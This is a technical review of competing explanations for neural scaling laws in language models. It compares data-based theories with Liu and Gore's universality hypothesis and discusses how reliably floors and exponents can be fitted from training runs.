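### The spectrum of the data

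The third derivation applies to linear models, whose mathematics is much simpler. Suppose each example is a list of measurements. The covariance matrix records how the measurements vary together. Its eigenvectors are independent patterns of variation, and each eigenvalue is the variance in one pattern. In a set of photographs, a few broad patterns, such as overall brightness, account for much of the variance, and many finer ones account for the rest. The list of eigenvalues in decreasing order is the spectrum, and it often follows a power law, with the i-th eigenvalue proportional to i^(−(1+α)).

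Roughly speaking, a linear model trained on D examples learns the D strongest patterns and misses the others. Its loss is the variance in the patterns it misses, which is the sum of i^(−(1+α)) over all i greater than D, or about D^(−α)/α. This is the same calculation as for skills, with variance in place of frequency. The approximation works best for steep spectra, where the patterns in a sample closely resemble the true ones. Bahri and colleagues, following methods of Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, obtained the same exponent without that restriction and showed that it also holds for the number of parameters.

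The spectral account and the manifold account can be two descriptions of the same thing. Bahri and colleagues work with kernels, functions that measure how similar two inputs are. A result that goes back to Hermann Weyl shows that if a kernel on a d-dimensional manifold has t continuous derivatives, its eigenvalues must fall at least as fast as i^(−(1+t/d)), where i is an eigenvalue's rank. If they fall no faster than that, the exponent of the loss is t/d, which is again inversely proportional to the dimension.

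To test the prediction, Bahri and colleagues passed images of handwritten digits through randomly initialised networks and measured the spectrum of the outputs. They then trained linear models on those outputs. The spectrum correctly predicted the exponents for both data and parameters, but the models were linear and the labels were artificial, generated by another linear model.

Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, solved a related model in which the amount of data and the number of parameters both vary. The spectrum of their artificial data followed a power law over many orders of magnitude. They note that data with equal variance in every direction would not have produced a power law in the loss. The spectral account also explains why the power law would end. If the data contain only M patterns, the sum stops at M, and the loss must fall faster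 than a power law as the model approaches the last pattern. In principle, researchers could look for that end in the spectrum before any training run reached it.

### An exponent from the statistics of text

The strongest evidence from language comes from *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, which predicts the exponent for data from two measurements. The first is the correlation between two tokens, which falls as n^(−β) with the distance n between them over the range that matters. The second is the uncertainty about the next token given the n tokens before it, measured as entropy, which falls towards its limit as n^(−γ).

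With D training tokens, random sampling adds noise of about D^(−1/2) to any estimate of a correlation. A model can therefore detect a correlation at distance n only if n^(−β) is larger than D^(−1/2). The longest usable distance is

n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use everything within that distance well. Its excess loss is then the uncertainty that remains for a reader who sees n* tokens, which is proportional to (n*)^(−γ), or

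D^(−γ/(2β))

The group tested this on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles.

| Dataset | γ | β | Predicted exponent for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

They trained transformers from scratch on increasing amounts of each dataset and fitted exponents to the loss curves. The confidence intervals of these exponents overlapped the predictions for all 8 points used on WikiText, and for up to 10 of the first 12 on TinyStories. They also examined the loss at each context length separately. These curves look quite different, but rescaling the data axis by n^(2β) and the loss axis by n^γ put them on a single curve. The agreement usually got visibly worse when β or γ moved outside its estimated range. A wrong theory would be much less likely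 to pass this test than to match one exponent.

The measurement of β is more independent of the networks than that of γ. β comes from counting pairs of tokens. The number of possible contexts grows exponentially with length, so the group estimated γ from the losses of trained models at short contexts instead of by counting. That would be a serious weakness if γ depended on the model, but other kinds of model gave consistent values, including a non-neural one that looks up matching strings of text.

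The range of the test is a bigger limitation. The usable distance reached only a few tens of tokens, whereas current models can read more than 100,000. On WikiText the correlations follow two different power laws, and the group used the one for distances up to about 32 tokens. The theory's formula implies that the exponent should change once a dataset is large enough to reveal correlations at longer distances, which could be tested. The rescaling also uses the whole loss, although the derivation concerns only the excess above its floor. The exponents may therefore be slopes that hold only over the tested range and would shrink as the loss approached its floor.

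### Choosing the examples

All these derivations assume that the training examples are a random sample. If the exponent comes from the data, choosing examples better might improve it. A random sample becomes more redundant as it grows. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) showed in theory that discarding examples in the right order could make the error fall faster than a power law in the number kept, perhaps even exponentially. They also observed faster-than-power-law improvement in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, on photographs of house numbers, and on ImageNet, a much larger collection.

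The result depends on having a good way to rank the examples. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that score each example and keep the best are generally unsuitable when they keep 30% of the data or less. Performance then drops sharply, and the advantage over the power law disappears. This is a serious restriction, because strong pruning should have brought the largest gains. It is also unclear whether selection, which succeeded on image collections, would change the exponent for a language model trained on trillions of tokens.

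Such experiments could help to distinguish between the mechanisms. In the skills model, an ideal curator would supply exactly τ examples of each skill, starting with the most common. D examples would then teach D/τ skills, and the exponent would rise from α/(α+1) to α. With α = 0.4, it would rise from 0.29 to 0.40, but with the α of 0.083 measured for Pythia, it would rise only from 0.077 to 0.083. Either way, the curve would still be a power law. An exponential improvement in a language model would therefore count against the skills model, even though it would support the broader view that the data determine the curve.

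### Whether the theory assumes its conclusion

Critics can object that these theories derive one power law by assuming another. The skills model assumes one in the frequencies, and the spectral theories assume one in the eigenvalues. *Neural Scaling Laws From Large-N Field Theory* (2024) calls power-law data a necessary condition for scaling laws. That claim is too strong in general, because Barkeshli and colleagues found scaling on random walks without any power-law structure.

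The objection has less force where researchers can measure the assumed power law separately. We learn something by deriving the loss from a measured spectrum, just as we do by deriving a planet's motion from a measured mass. The objection also does not apply to the manifold argument, which assumes only that the data are smooth and have a finite dimension. But it does identify a gap, because a theory that starts from a power law in the data does not explain why such different kinds of data would have one.

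In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill (2024) tries to fill this gap with percolation theory, the study of how randomly placed links join points into clusters. Brill treats all possible inputs as points on a high-dimensional grid, where two neighbouring points are linked if the same rule handles both. When links are rare, the points form many small clusters, each a separate subtask, and when links are common, one huge cluster dominates. Near the threshold between these two cases, clusters of all sizes exist, and their sizes follow a power law.

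Random linking produces this power law, so the model doesn't have to assume it. On a grid with six or more dimensions, the number of clusters of size s falls as s^(−5/2) at the threshold. The k-th largest cluster then has size proportional to k^(−2), which is the skills model with α = 1. Above the threshold, the dominant cluster acts as a single data manifold. The skills and manifold accounts are therefore two cases of the same model.

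But the power law holds over a wide range of sizes only near the threshold, and nothing in the model explains why the data would be there. Brill answers that people select datasets worth learning from. Far below the threshold a network can do little except memorise, and far above it the single function is too complicated to learn efficiently. This is plausible, but the power law then depends on a closeness to the threshold that is itself unexplained. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) similarly derives a power law in learning time by assuming that learning faces obstacles whose heights follow an exponential distribution.

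Brill tested the model on simulated clusters with a form of nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts the value of a new point from the closest known one, and the results matched the theory well. He did not train neural networks or look for clusters in real data. The theory predicts an exponent of 0.5 for data, well above the 0.28 and 0.37 that researchers have fitted to Hoffmann and colleagues' runs. Brill treats 0.5 as the best achievable value and concludes that language models may still have room to improve. If 0.5 is the maximum, only a higher exponent would contradict the theory, so the lower values in present models provide little evidence for it.

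### From linear models to trained networks

The spectral theory is the most rigorous of these accounts but the furthest from a transformer. It describes models with fixed features, where training only adjusts the weight of each feature. Very wide networks behave like this under certain conditions, but language models learn new features as they train. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) says it is unclear how the existing theories carry over to language models. The derivation from the statistics of text does not apply to fixed-feature models, because they would learn too slowly to make good use of long contexts.

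A partial reply is that at least some of what a network does to its input preserves the power law in the spectrum. In *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026) studied a layer with random weights followed by a nonlinear function. They proved that, for Gaussian data and polynomial nonlinearities, the eigenvalues keep the input's exponent up to a logarithmic correction. Maloney and colleagues had earlier found a similar result with ReLUs on artificial data and real images, although the fitted exponent decreased slightly.

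These results concern random weights, and training changes the weights. Bahri and colleagues found that the loss fell noticeably faster with scale for trained features than for random ones. The spectrum of the raw data therefore cannot determine the exponent by itself, because the exponent also depends on what the network learns.

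## The view that the power law comes from how networks represent and learn

More recently, Liu and Gore (2026) argued in *Neural Scaling Universality* that a few general features of present language models fix the exponents, while the data and the finer details of the architecture change only the coefficients. If they are right, better data can lower the loss at every scale but cannot make it fall faster. They borrow the idea of universality from statistical physics, where a magnet losing its magnetism and a fluid at its critical point can share the same exponents. In this position paper, they present their claim as a hypothesis that needs more testing. They base it on three earlier papers from the same group at MIT, about training time, network width and network depth.

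### Training time and the softmax

A language model ends with a function called the softmax. The network gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax turns the scores y into probabilities:

q_i = e^(y_i) / Σ_j e^(y_j)

To give one token nearly all the probability, the network must score it far above the others. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this requirement slows learning in a characteristic way whenever the true distribution is peaked, with most of the probability on a few tokens.

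Suppose the network already ranks the tokens correctly and only has to spread the scores further apart. Let β be their standard deviation. Most of the remaining loss comes from cases where the two leading scores are nearly tied, and the share of such cases shrinks as 1/β, so the excess loss does too. Gradient descent changes β at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which shrinks as 1/β²:

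dβ/dτ ∝ 1/β²

So β³ grows in proportion to τ, and the excess loss falls as τ^(−1/3). Here τ is the sum of the learning rates over all training steps, which is proportional to the number of steps if the learning rate is constant.

The derivation assumes only that the distribution is peaked, and nothing else about the data. But it holds only while β is large and still well below β*, the spread that would reproduce the true distribution. Close to β*, the loss should approach its minimum exponentially. The group tested this on a one-layer network with 32 inputs and 128 outputs, trained to imitate a fixed network of the same shape. When they raised β* from about 0.6 to about 600, the loss curve changed from roughly exponential to a power law with an exponent of 1/3. They found the same exponent after adding power-law structure to the data, after adding layers, and in a network that classified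 handwritten digits.

It is less clear whether language falls within the range where the derivation holds. The group used the floor fitted by Hoffmann and colleagues to estimate that β* for language is at least 6.87, if the scores follow a normal distribution. The power law should begin when β reaches about 4.55. Since β grows as the cube root of training time, going from 4.55 to 6.87 takes only about 3.4 times as much training, which leaves little room for a clean power law. However, this estimate uses an average, and β* would be much larger for the many tokens that are almost certain given the text before them.

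The direct evidence is better. Liu and colleagues evaluated saved checkpoints of Pythia, the family of transformers that Michaud and colleagues also used. After subtracting a fitted floor for each model, they found that the later parts of the loss curves fell on a single line with an exponent close to 1/3. OLMo, another open family, gave similar results. In Pythia, the spread of the scores at first grew with an exponent near 1/3, as predicted, but then stopped growing while the loss kept falling along the same power law. They attribute the later improvement to weights that change direction instead of size. They also saw this in their one-layer network, but their derivation doesn't cover it, so they have only a rough argument for the exponent in the later part of training.

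### Width and overlapping features

A network of width m represents each token as a list of m numbers. A space with m dimensions can hold at most m directions that are all at right angles to one another. A language model needs many more, since the vocabulary alone may have 50,000 tokens and the width is at most several thousand. Networks therefore give features directions that are only nearly at right angles, which researchers call superposition. Features then interfere with one another, because each slightly activates the others.

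The size of the interference follows from geometry. Two random directions in m dimensions have a squared overlap of 1/m on average, and careful arrangement cannot improve much on this. For ν unit vectors, the largest overlap is at least

√((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)))

which approaches 1/√m when ν is much larger than m. If the loss is proportional to the squared overlap, it falls as 1/m, so doubling the width halves this part of the loss.

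Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tested the argument on a small network that compressed 10,240 features into far fewer dimensions and then reconstructed them. They controlled the degree of superposition with weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters during training. With strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/m whether the feature frequencies declined as a power law, exponentially or linearly. With weak superposition, the network represented only the most common features, and the loss followed a power law only if the frequencies did. The weak case is essentially the skills model of Michaud and colleagues, so the two views apply to this network under different conditions.

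The data can still determine the exponent under strong superposition. When the frequency of the k-th most common feature fell as k^(−a), the measured exponent was about 1 or 2(a − 1), whichever was larger, so the frequencies affect the exponent only when a exceeds 1.5. For tokens a is close to 1, but a language model also represents features that are not tokens. Michaud and colleagues' rough estimate of a for skills is 1.24, which is not far below 1.5.

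In four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues found that the squared overlaps between token directions fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. This exponent is close to 1, but the wider models in these families also tend to be deeper, so the result does not isolate the effect of width.

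### Depth and averaging

A transformer passes each token's representation through a stack of ℓ layers, and each layer adds an update. Suppose every layer makes its own estimate of the same quantity, and the network averages them. Let A be the mean squared error of a single estimate, and C the mean product of the errors of two different layers. The squared error of the average is then

C + (A − C)/ℓ

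Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, use this equation to explain how loss depends on depth. The equation holds for any ℓ estimates, but whether A and C approach constants as the network gets deeper is an empirical question. If they do, the part of the error that differs between layers shrinks as 1/ℓ, and the part that all layers share remains.

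Early layers could also handle grammar and later ones meaning, or each layer could move the representation a small step along a smooth path. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, looked for signs of both. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the middle layers changed the representation by similar small amounts for 99.6% of tokens. Almost the only tokens that stopped changing early were the first ones in each document, whereas simple inputs should have done so too if the layers built on one another. Deeper models made smaller changes at each layer, and the directions of consecutive changes were only weakly related, which is evidence against a smooth path.

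The group also fitted separate terms for width and depth to the runs of Hoffmann and colleagues (the Chinchilla data) and found a depth exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3. In experiments with small networks, following a smooth path gave an exponent of about 3 after enough training. The fit therefore favours averaging, but it is too imprecise to show that the exponent is exactly 1.

### How the exponents combine

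Liu and Gore add the three terms to a floor:

L = E + c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

A large transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters, so 1% more width costs twice as many parameters as 1% more depth. For a fixed number of parameters, the loss is lowest when the width term is twice the depth term:

c_m/m = 2c_ℓ/ℓ

Width and depth should therefore grow in proportion, each as N^(1/3), so that both terms fall as N^(−1/3). If a model trains on each token once, with constant learning rate and batch size, τ is proportional to D, so the exponent for tokens is also 1/3. Because the exponents are equal, parameters and tokens should both grow as C^(1/2) for the best use of compute, and the excess loss then falls as C^(−1/6). Ten times as much compute cuts the excess loss by about 32%, and halving the excess loss takes 64 times as much compute.

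The formula also accounts for Kaplan and colleagues' finding that a network's shape has little effect. With the coefficients fitted to the Chinchilla data, the best ratio of width to depth is about 64, but any ratio between 20 and 180 adds less than 5% to the excess loss of a compute-optimal model of that size.

In their main fits, Liu and Gore fixed the exponents at the predicted values and adjusted only the coefficients and the floor. As a check, they let the exponents vary. The third dataset below, Farseer, comes from models that another group designed and trained.

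| Data | Exponents for model size | Exponent for time or tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | width 1, depth 1, parameters 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pythia, four models | not fitted freely | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla, 235 of 245 runs | width 0.87 ± 0.06, depth 0.97 ± 0.20 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer, 324 of 404 runs | parameters 0.30 ± 0.01 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |

For width and depth in Pythia, they fitted two coefficients and a floor to the six largest models. They acknowledge that the narrow range of sizes makes this evidence "less strongly conclusive" than the evidence for time.

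The agreement is good, but the true uncertainties must be larger than the stated ones. The depth paper had fitted about 200 of the same Chinchilla runs and found 0.98 for width and 0.30 ± 0.01 for tokens. Including more of the runs moved the token exponent by four times its stated error. Liu and Gore also chose how many runs to drop by minimising the uncertainty of the fit with fixed exponents, which may favour runs that suit those exponents. For Farseer, they dropped the 80 runs with the highest loss, and the parameter exponent was still three stated errors below 1/3.

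They report a nearly perfect fit for the compute exponent of 1/6, but they found the best model size for each budget from curves that already assumed exponents of 1/3, so this is not an independent test. Barkeshli and colleagues provide a better one. They fitted a neural network to the Chinchilla data without assuming exponents for parameters or tokens, and obtained a compute exponent of 0.16.

### Random walks on a random graph

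All of these language models learned from text, which is full of power laws, so their loss curves cannot show whether a power law in the loss requires one in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues tested this with random walks on a graph without such power laws. They gave every pair of 8,192 points the same small chance of a link, which left each point with about 13 neighbours and little variation between points. Walks on this graph visit the points about equally often, and the correlation between steps decays exponentially. The group trained two-layer transformers of different widths to predict the next point in a walk from a context of up to 50 steps, and kept the best result from a range of learning rates for each combination of model size and data. The excess loss fell as a power law, with an exponent of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for tokens.

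A counting argument shows how a power law can arise here. The best prediction depends only on the current point, so the task is to learn a table of probabilities, which a learner can estimate by counting how often each step occurs. If a point has k neighbours, the learner must estimate k − 1 independent probabilities. After n visits to that point, the errors in these estimates add about (k − 1)/(2n) to the loss there. Points with more visits have smaller errors but count for more in the average, and the two effects cancel exactly. The excess loss over the whole graph is therefore half the number of independent probabilities divided by D, or about 49,000/D for this graph.

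This is the variance-limited exponent of 1 that Bahri and colleagues derived for any data. The transformers learned more slowly than the counting rule, with an exponent of 0.75, so counting can produce a power law here but doesn't explain the one the group measured. It also can't predict the exponent for parameters, because the counting learner stores the whole table.

The group repeated the experiment on other graphs and on simplified language. In the simplest language, each token was drawn according to how often it follows the previous token in real web text. Transformers with one or two layers generated more complex text. Most of these runs used maximal update parameterisation, which adjusts the initial weights and learning rates to a network's width.

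| Training data for two-layer transformers | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random graph, 1,000 points | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Random graph, 8,000 points | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Random graph, 50,000 points | 2.44 | 1.36 |
| Pairs of tokens from web text | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |
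| Web text, standard parameterisation | 0.35 | 0.51 |

The random graphs show that the data need not contain a power law, but they do not support fixed exponents, since both exponents at least roughly double from the 8,000-point graph to the 50,000-point graph. The group warns that the random-graph results depended on careful searches over the training settings, so the individual values may not be reliable.

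The results for simplified language are a more serious problem for a theory of fixed exponents. As the data become more like real text, the parameter exponent falls from 0.98 to 0.50, although the architecture stays the same. The 1/m law predicts no such change. A two-layer network of width m has about 24m² parameters in its layers and, with this vocabulary, 50,257m in its token embeddings. Over widths from 128 to 4,096, a loss that falls as 1/m would therefore give parameter exponents between about 0.6 and 0.95 on any of these datasets. The measured exponent is close to the upper end of that range for token pairs and below the range for real text. The last row of the table suggests that the training method matters too, though those runs also used a different context length and batch size.

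Liu and Gore could reply that their formula applies only to large, well-trained models, and that these networks are too small. That may be true, and they dropped small models or poorly trained runs from their own fits for the same reason. But a theory of fixed exponents then needs a criterion for when a model is large enough, and it must be possible to apply that criterion before anyone sees the loss curve.

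### Predicted and measured exponents for tokens

The exponent for tokens allows the most direct comparison, because both views predict it and several groups have measured it.

| Source | Exponent for tokens |
|---|---|
| Prediction from word correlations | 0.14 for WikiText, 0.19 for TinyStories |
| Prediction of Liu and Gore | 0.33 |
| Chinchilla data, original fit | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla data, replication by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.37 |
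| Chinchilla data, separate fit for each model size by Barkeshli and colleagues | 0.41 on average |
| Small transformers on web text, Barkeshli and colleagues | 0.36 to 0.55 |

The prediction of 1/3 falls in the middle of the Chinchilla results, but those range from 0.28 to 0.41 for the same set of runs, so a theory that predicted 0.3 or 0.4 would have matched them about as well. Brill's percolation theory predicts 0.5, near the middle of the results for small transformers. *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu's essay on the three papers, sets out to explain why the Chinchilla exponents are 0.34 and 0.28. The exponents are also weak evidence because the group knew the values that the theory had to match, whereas Farseer is closer to an independent test.

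Liu and Gore suggest that each view may be right at a different stage of training. Early on, a model's predictions are spread over many tokens, the softmax is only weakly nonlinear, and the exponent depends on the data. Later, the predictions become peaked and the exponent changes to 1/3. They say the values of 0.14 to 0.19 match early training of language models, and that the loss falls more steeply afterwards.

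This is plausible, but only if the later process replaces the earlier one. If learning the data's structure and sharpening the predictions each added a separate term to the loss, the term with the smaller exponent would eventually dominate, so the curve could flatten from an exponent of 1/3 to 0.15 but not steepen from 0.15 to 1/3. The small transformers are also hard to fit into this account, since their exponents are above 1/3 rather than below it.

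The difference may have a simpler cause. The tests of the word-correlation theory fitted the loss without a floor, which makes the exponent look smaller, while the other measurements in the table use the excess loss above the floor. Refitting the WikiText and TinyStories curves with a floor would show how much of the difference remains, without any new training.

### An experiment to separate the two views

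A decisive experiment would change the statistics of the text while keeping the architecture and next-token entropy the same. Researchers could generate two artificial languages for which the word-correlation theory predicts token exponents of 0.15 and 0.6, then train the same transformers on both over several orders of magnitude of data, fitting a floor each time. If the data determine the exponents, the two curves should keep their different slopes. If Liu and Gore are right, both exponents should approach 1/3 once the predictions are peaked, and the curves should differ only in their coefficients. Under their account by training stage, the first curve would have to get steeper and the second shallower, which is an even more distinctive prediction.

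Peng and colleagues did something similar on a small scale, with depth in place of data. They varied the spectrum of the inputs and compared ordinary softmax attention with a linear version. Attention is the part of each layer that draws on information from other tokens. The network saw examples with numerical labels and had to predict the label of a new input. When the answer was the label of the matching example, networks with linear attention improved with depth as a power law whose exponent depended on the spectrum, while a single layer with softmax attention solved the task completely. When the answer was the average label of the two closest examples, networks with linear attention stopped improving after one or two layers. With softmax attention, the loss above its plateau fell roughly in inverse proportion to depth for every spectrum they tried.

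The results suggest that a softmax can remove the influence of the spectrum. With linear attention, the network learned strong patterns in the data before weak ones, whereas with the softmax it learned them at similar rates. The account by training stage depends on this kind of effect. But the two kinds of attention never produced power laws on the same task, so the experiment does not show an exponent changing from a data-dependent value to a fixed one. The main softmax model was also built so that every layer read the same unchanged examples and the network averaged the results, so the finding that it averages over depth is less informative.

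The opposite experiment would keep the text fixed and change the network. Liu predicts that if layers built on one another instead of averaging, the compute exponent could rise from 1/6 to as much as 1/5. Liu is less confident about a second change, in which the model would first choose a small group of likely tokens and then a token within it. This would make the predictions less peaked, and in the best case the exponent could reach 1/3. Nobody has yet built a language model that achieves either increase. If the exponent did rise on the same text, the data alone could not determine it.

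## How far the measurements single out one curve

Both accounts of the cause assume that the loss follows a power law, and researchers test them by comparing exponents that often differ only in the second decimal place. The evidence is rarely more than a few hundred noisy points, which may not be enough to determine the functional form, or the floor, coefficient and exponent within a given form. A mistake in the form or in these values has little effect on predictions inside the measured range but can have a large effect outside it.

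### A power law against an exponential

The exponential that Barkeshli and colleagues tried on web text, L = a + b·e^(−cx), also fit worse than the power law on their other datasets, although both curves have three adjustable numbers and a floor. They report that the power law's mean squared error was 50 to 100 times lower for scaling with data and 5 to 100 times lower for scaling with parameters. The exception is random walks on the 8,000-point graph, where the averages they list imply smaller ratios, about 24 for data and 7 for parameters.

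The power law clearly fit better, but an exponential is easy to beat. Whatever its constants, an exponential falls from 90% of the initial excess loss to 10% while scale grows 22-fold. A power law with an exponent of 0.3 takes a 1,500-fold increase to fall that far. So if the loss declines gradually over a thousandfold increase in scale, almost any slowly falling curve will fit better than an exponential.

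Clauset, Shalizi and Newman set a higher standard in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (2009). They estimate the exponent by maximum likelihood, and also estimate the size above which the power law is supposed to hold. They then generate many artificial datasets from the fitted law, and reject the law if a tenth or fewer of them fit it as badly as the real data do. Finally, they compare the power law with plausible alternatives, including the log-normal and the stretched exponential.

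They wrote these rules for probability distributions, but each has a rough counterpart for curves fitted to training runs. An analyst can fix in advance which small runs to leave out, compare the residuals with the variation between repeated runs, and test the power law against curves that might fit better. Most published data don't allow the comparison with repeated runs. In the four collections of language-model runs that *Ambiguous Fits* analyses, every loss comes from a single run, so nobody can tell from those data whether a residual of 0.5% is noise or a fault in the equation.

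### Forecasting the larger runs

A form with more adjustable parameters can usually fit the same runs more closely, so a fair comparison has to hold out the largest runs and test how well each form predicts them. In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) compared the first four forms below this way on about 90 tasks, before the broken power law was proposed.

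| Form | Equation | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain power law | L = A·x^(−α) | 2 |
| Power law with a floor | L = E + A·x^(−α) | 3 |
| Shifted power law | L = A·(1/x + g)^α | 3 |
| S-shaped curve | (L − E)/(L₀ − L)^k = A·x^(−α) | 4 |
| Power law with one break | L = E + A·x^(−α)·(1 + (x/b)^(1/s))^(−cs) | 6 |

In the S-shaped form, the curve is nearly flat while L is close to L₀, the error of random guessing. Once L is well below L₀, the curve approaches a power law with a floor. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that this form forecast the held-out runs more accurately than the other three in each area they tried.

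They explained the result with an artificial problem that had a known error floor. A simple classifier had to sort points on a sphere in 100 dimensions into two classes. A fifth of the labels were flipped, so no classifier could get below an error of 0.2. The power law with a floor was accurate only after they removed the smaller datasets, on which the classifier had not yet settled into its final rate of improvement. The S-shaped form was accurate with or without those datasets. Since it becomes a power law at large scale, its success is evidence that some points in ordinary fits lie outside the range where the power law holds, not that the power law is wrong.

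The contest also has limits. The held-out runs extended only a factor of two beyond the fitted ones. Of the tasks, 72 measured the error rate of image classifiers given a few examples of each class, and only five were language modelling.

A close fit can leave the exponent poorly determined. For one of the image tasks, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained a vision transformer on up to 500 million images and found that power laws with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 fitted its error almost equally well. Halving the excess error takes 18 times as much data with an exponent of 0.24, but about 6 times as much with 0.40. The best fit had an exponent of 0.24, but 0.40 gave better forecasts for one to two billion images. The researchers found 0.40 by looking at the held-out runs, though, so those runs can't also be used to test it.

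*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) introduced the last form in the table, in which the slope changes by c around the scale b, and s sets how gradual the change is. With more than one break, the form can describe a loss that falls, rises and falls again. But if x is much smaller than b, the factor in brackets is almost exactly 1, whatever the values of c and s, so fitting even this form cannot reveal a break far beyond the data.

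Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, tried to estimate realistically how uncertain such forecasts are. They trained a transformer on artificial scaling curves, some with breaks, to predict a range of continuations from the first part of a curve. They report better forecasts and uncertainty estimates than earlier methods. But for falling curves with breaks, they always ended the first part after the last break, because they considered an unforeseen break too hard to predict. Their uncertainty estimates for falling curves therefore leave out the possibility of a new break. They also point out that a flat stretch of data can mean either that the model being measured has nearly reached its floor or that it has not yet started to improve.

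*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most elaborate form. It describes how the loss changes when parameters, data, training steps and settings such as the learning rate all vary together, and it allows for overfitting. They report "considerably more accurate" extrapolation than simpler forms gave across a varied set of tasks, including one forecast ten times beyond the data in several quantities at once. They argue in part that adding relevant variables can never make the loss less predictable in principle. That is true if one knows the exact relation between the variables, but an analyst has to estimate every extra constant from the same limited set of runs. Close to the best achievable loss, their equation reduces to a floor plus a separate power law for each resource.

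*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) reports losses that allow a smaller comparison. The paper studies DiLoCo, a method in which several groups of processors train copies of a model and synchronise them only occasionally, but it also includes seven models trained in the ordinary way for comparison, with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters. A plain power law fitted to the five smallest of these models forecasts a loss of 2.289 for the largest. Adding a fitted floor of about 0.8 raises the forecast to 2.320. The measured loss was 2.326.

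The floor clearly helps, but the five runs hardly determine its value. Any floor between 0.5 and 1.0 fits them with a typical error of about 0.003, and the exponent varies from 0.12 to 0.15 across that range. For a model a thousand times larger than the fifth, floors of 0.5 and 1.0 give forecasts of 1.45 and 1.60. Charles and colleagues fitted laws to all seven sizes, used them to forecast models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, and found the forecasts accurate. The 10-billion-parameter model is about four times the size of the largest model in the fit.

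### Trading the floor against the exponent

A lower floor with a smaller exponent can give almost the same curve as a higher floor with a larger exponent. The table compares two such curves.

| Scale x | 2 + 1.5·x^(−0.3) | 1.8 + 1.7·x^(−0.235) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.75 | 2.79 | +1.4% |
| 100 | 2.38 | 2.38 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2.09 | 2.00 | −4.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.02 | 1.87 | −7.8% |

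From x = 1 to 100, the curves never differ by more than about 1.4%. Yet only the curve with the lower floor ever reaches a loss of 2.0, at a scale of about 9,000. Adjusting that curve to 1.8 + 1.675·x^(−0.238) reduces the largest gap to about 0.7%, which is as large as the difference that Kaplan and colleagues expected between two runs with different random seeds. With one run at each of five scales, an analyst would have little chance of telling these curves apart.

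The trade-off follows from the shape of the equation. Suppose an analyst lowers the floor by δ. To keep the fit, the excess-loss term must rise by δ at every measured scale. A small increase of p in the coefficient and a small decrease of q in the exponent raise that term by

(p + A·q·ln x)·x^(−α)

This equals δ at every scale only if

p + A·q·ln x = δ·x^α

The left side is a straight line when plotted against ln x, and the right side curves upwards. If x^α changes little over the measured range, the curve is nearly straight and the changes almost cancel. For runs that span a factor of R in scale, the best choice of p and q leaves a mismatch of about

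δ·(α·ln R)²/16

If the assumed floor is wrong by 0.2 and each loss has noise of 0.02, the mismatch between curve and data exceeds the noise once the runs cover about 2 factors of ten for an exponent of 0.3, about 4 for 0.15, and about 7 for 0.075. Small exponents make the floor much harder to find, which helps to explain why Kaplan and colleagues could leave it out.

Experiments with small models show the same weakness. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to separate samples of runs on models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The resulting curves agreed well near the data, but their floors varied widely, so their long-range forecasts did too. This uncertainty affected the choice of where to place the normalisation step in each transformer layer. When they fitted a separate floor for each design, normalising after the layer's main computation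 appeared to become better at sizes beyond those they had tested. When they required both designs to share a floor, normalising beforehand remained better. They recommended normalising beforehand, partly because it did better where the curves were most reliable.

### The Chinchilla formula and its replication

Adding a second resource brings more constants to estimate. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula named after their model, Chinchilla:

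L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The formula adds the penalty for a limited model to the penalty for limited data, which implies that doubling the data lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Barkeshli and colleagues object that this additive form has little theoretical support and often fits poorly. They prefer to fit a separate power law in N for each value of D, with its own floor, coefficient and exponent. Others have kept a single formula but raised the sum of the two penalties to a fitted power, which lets the effect of data depend on model size.

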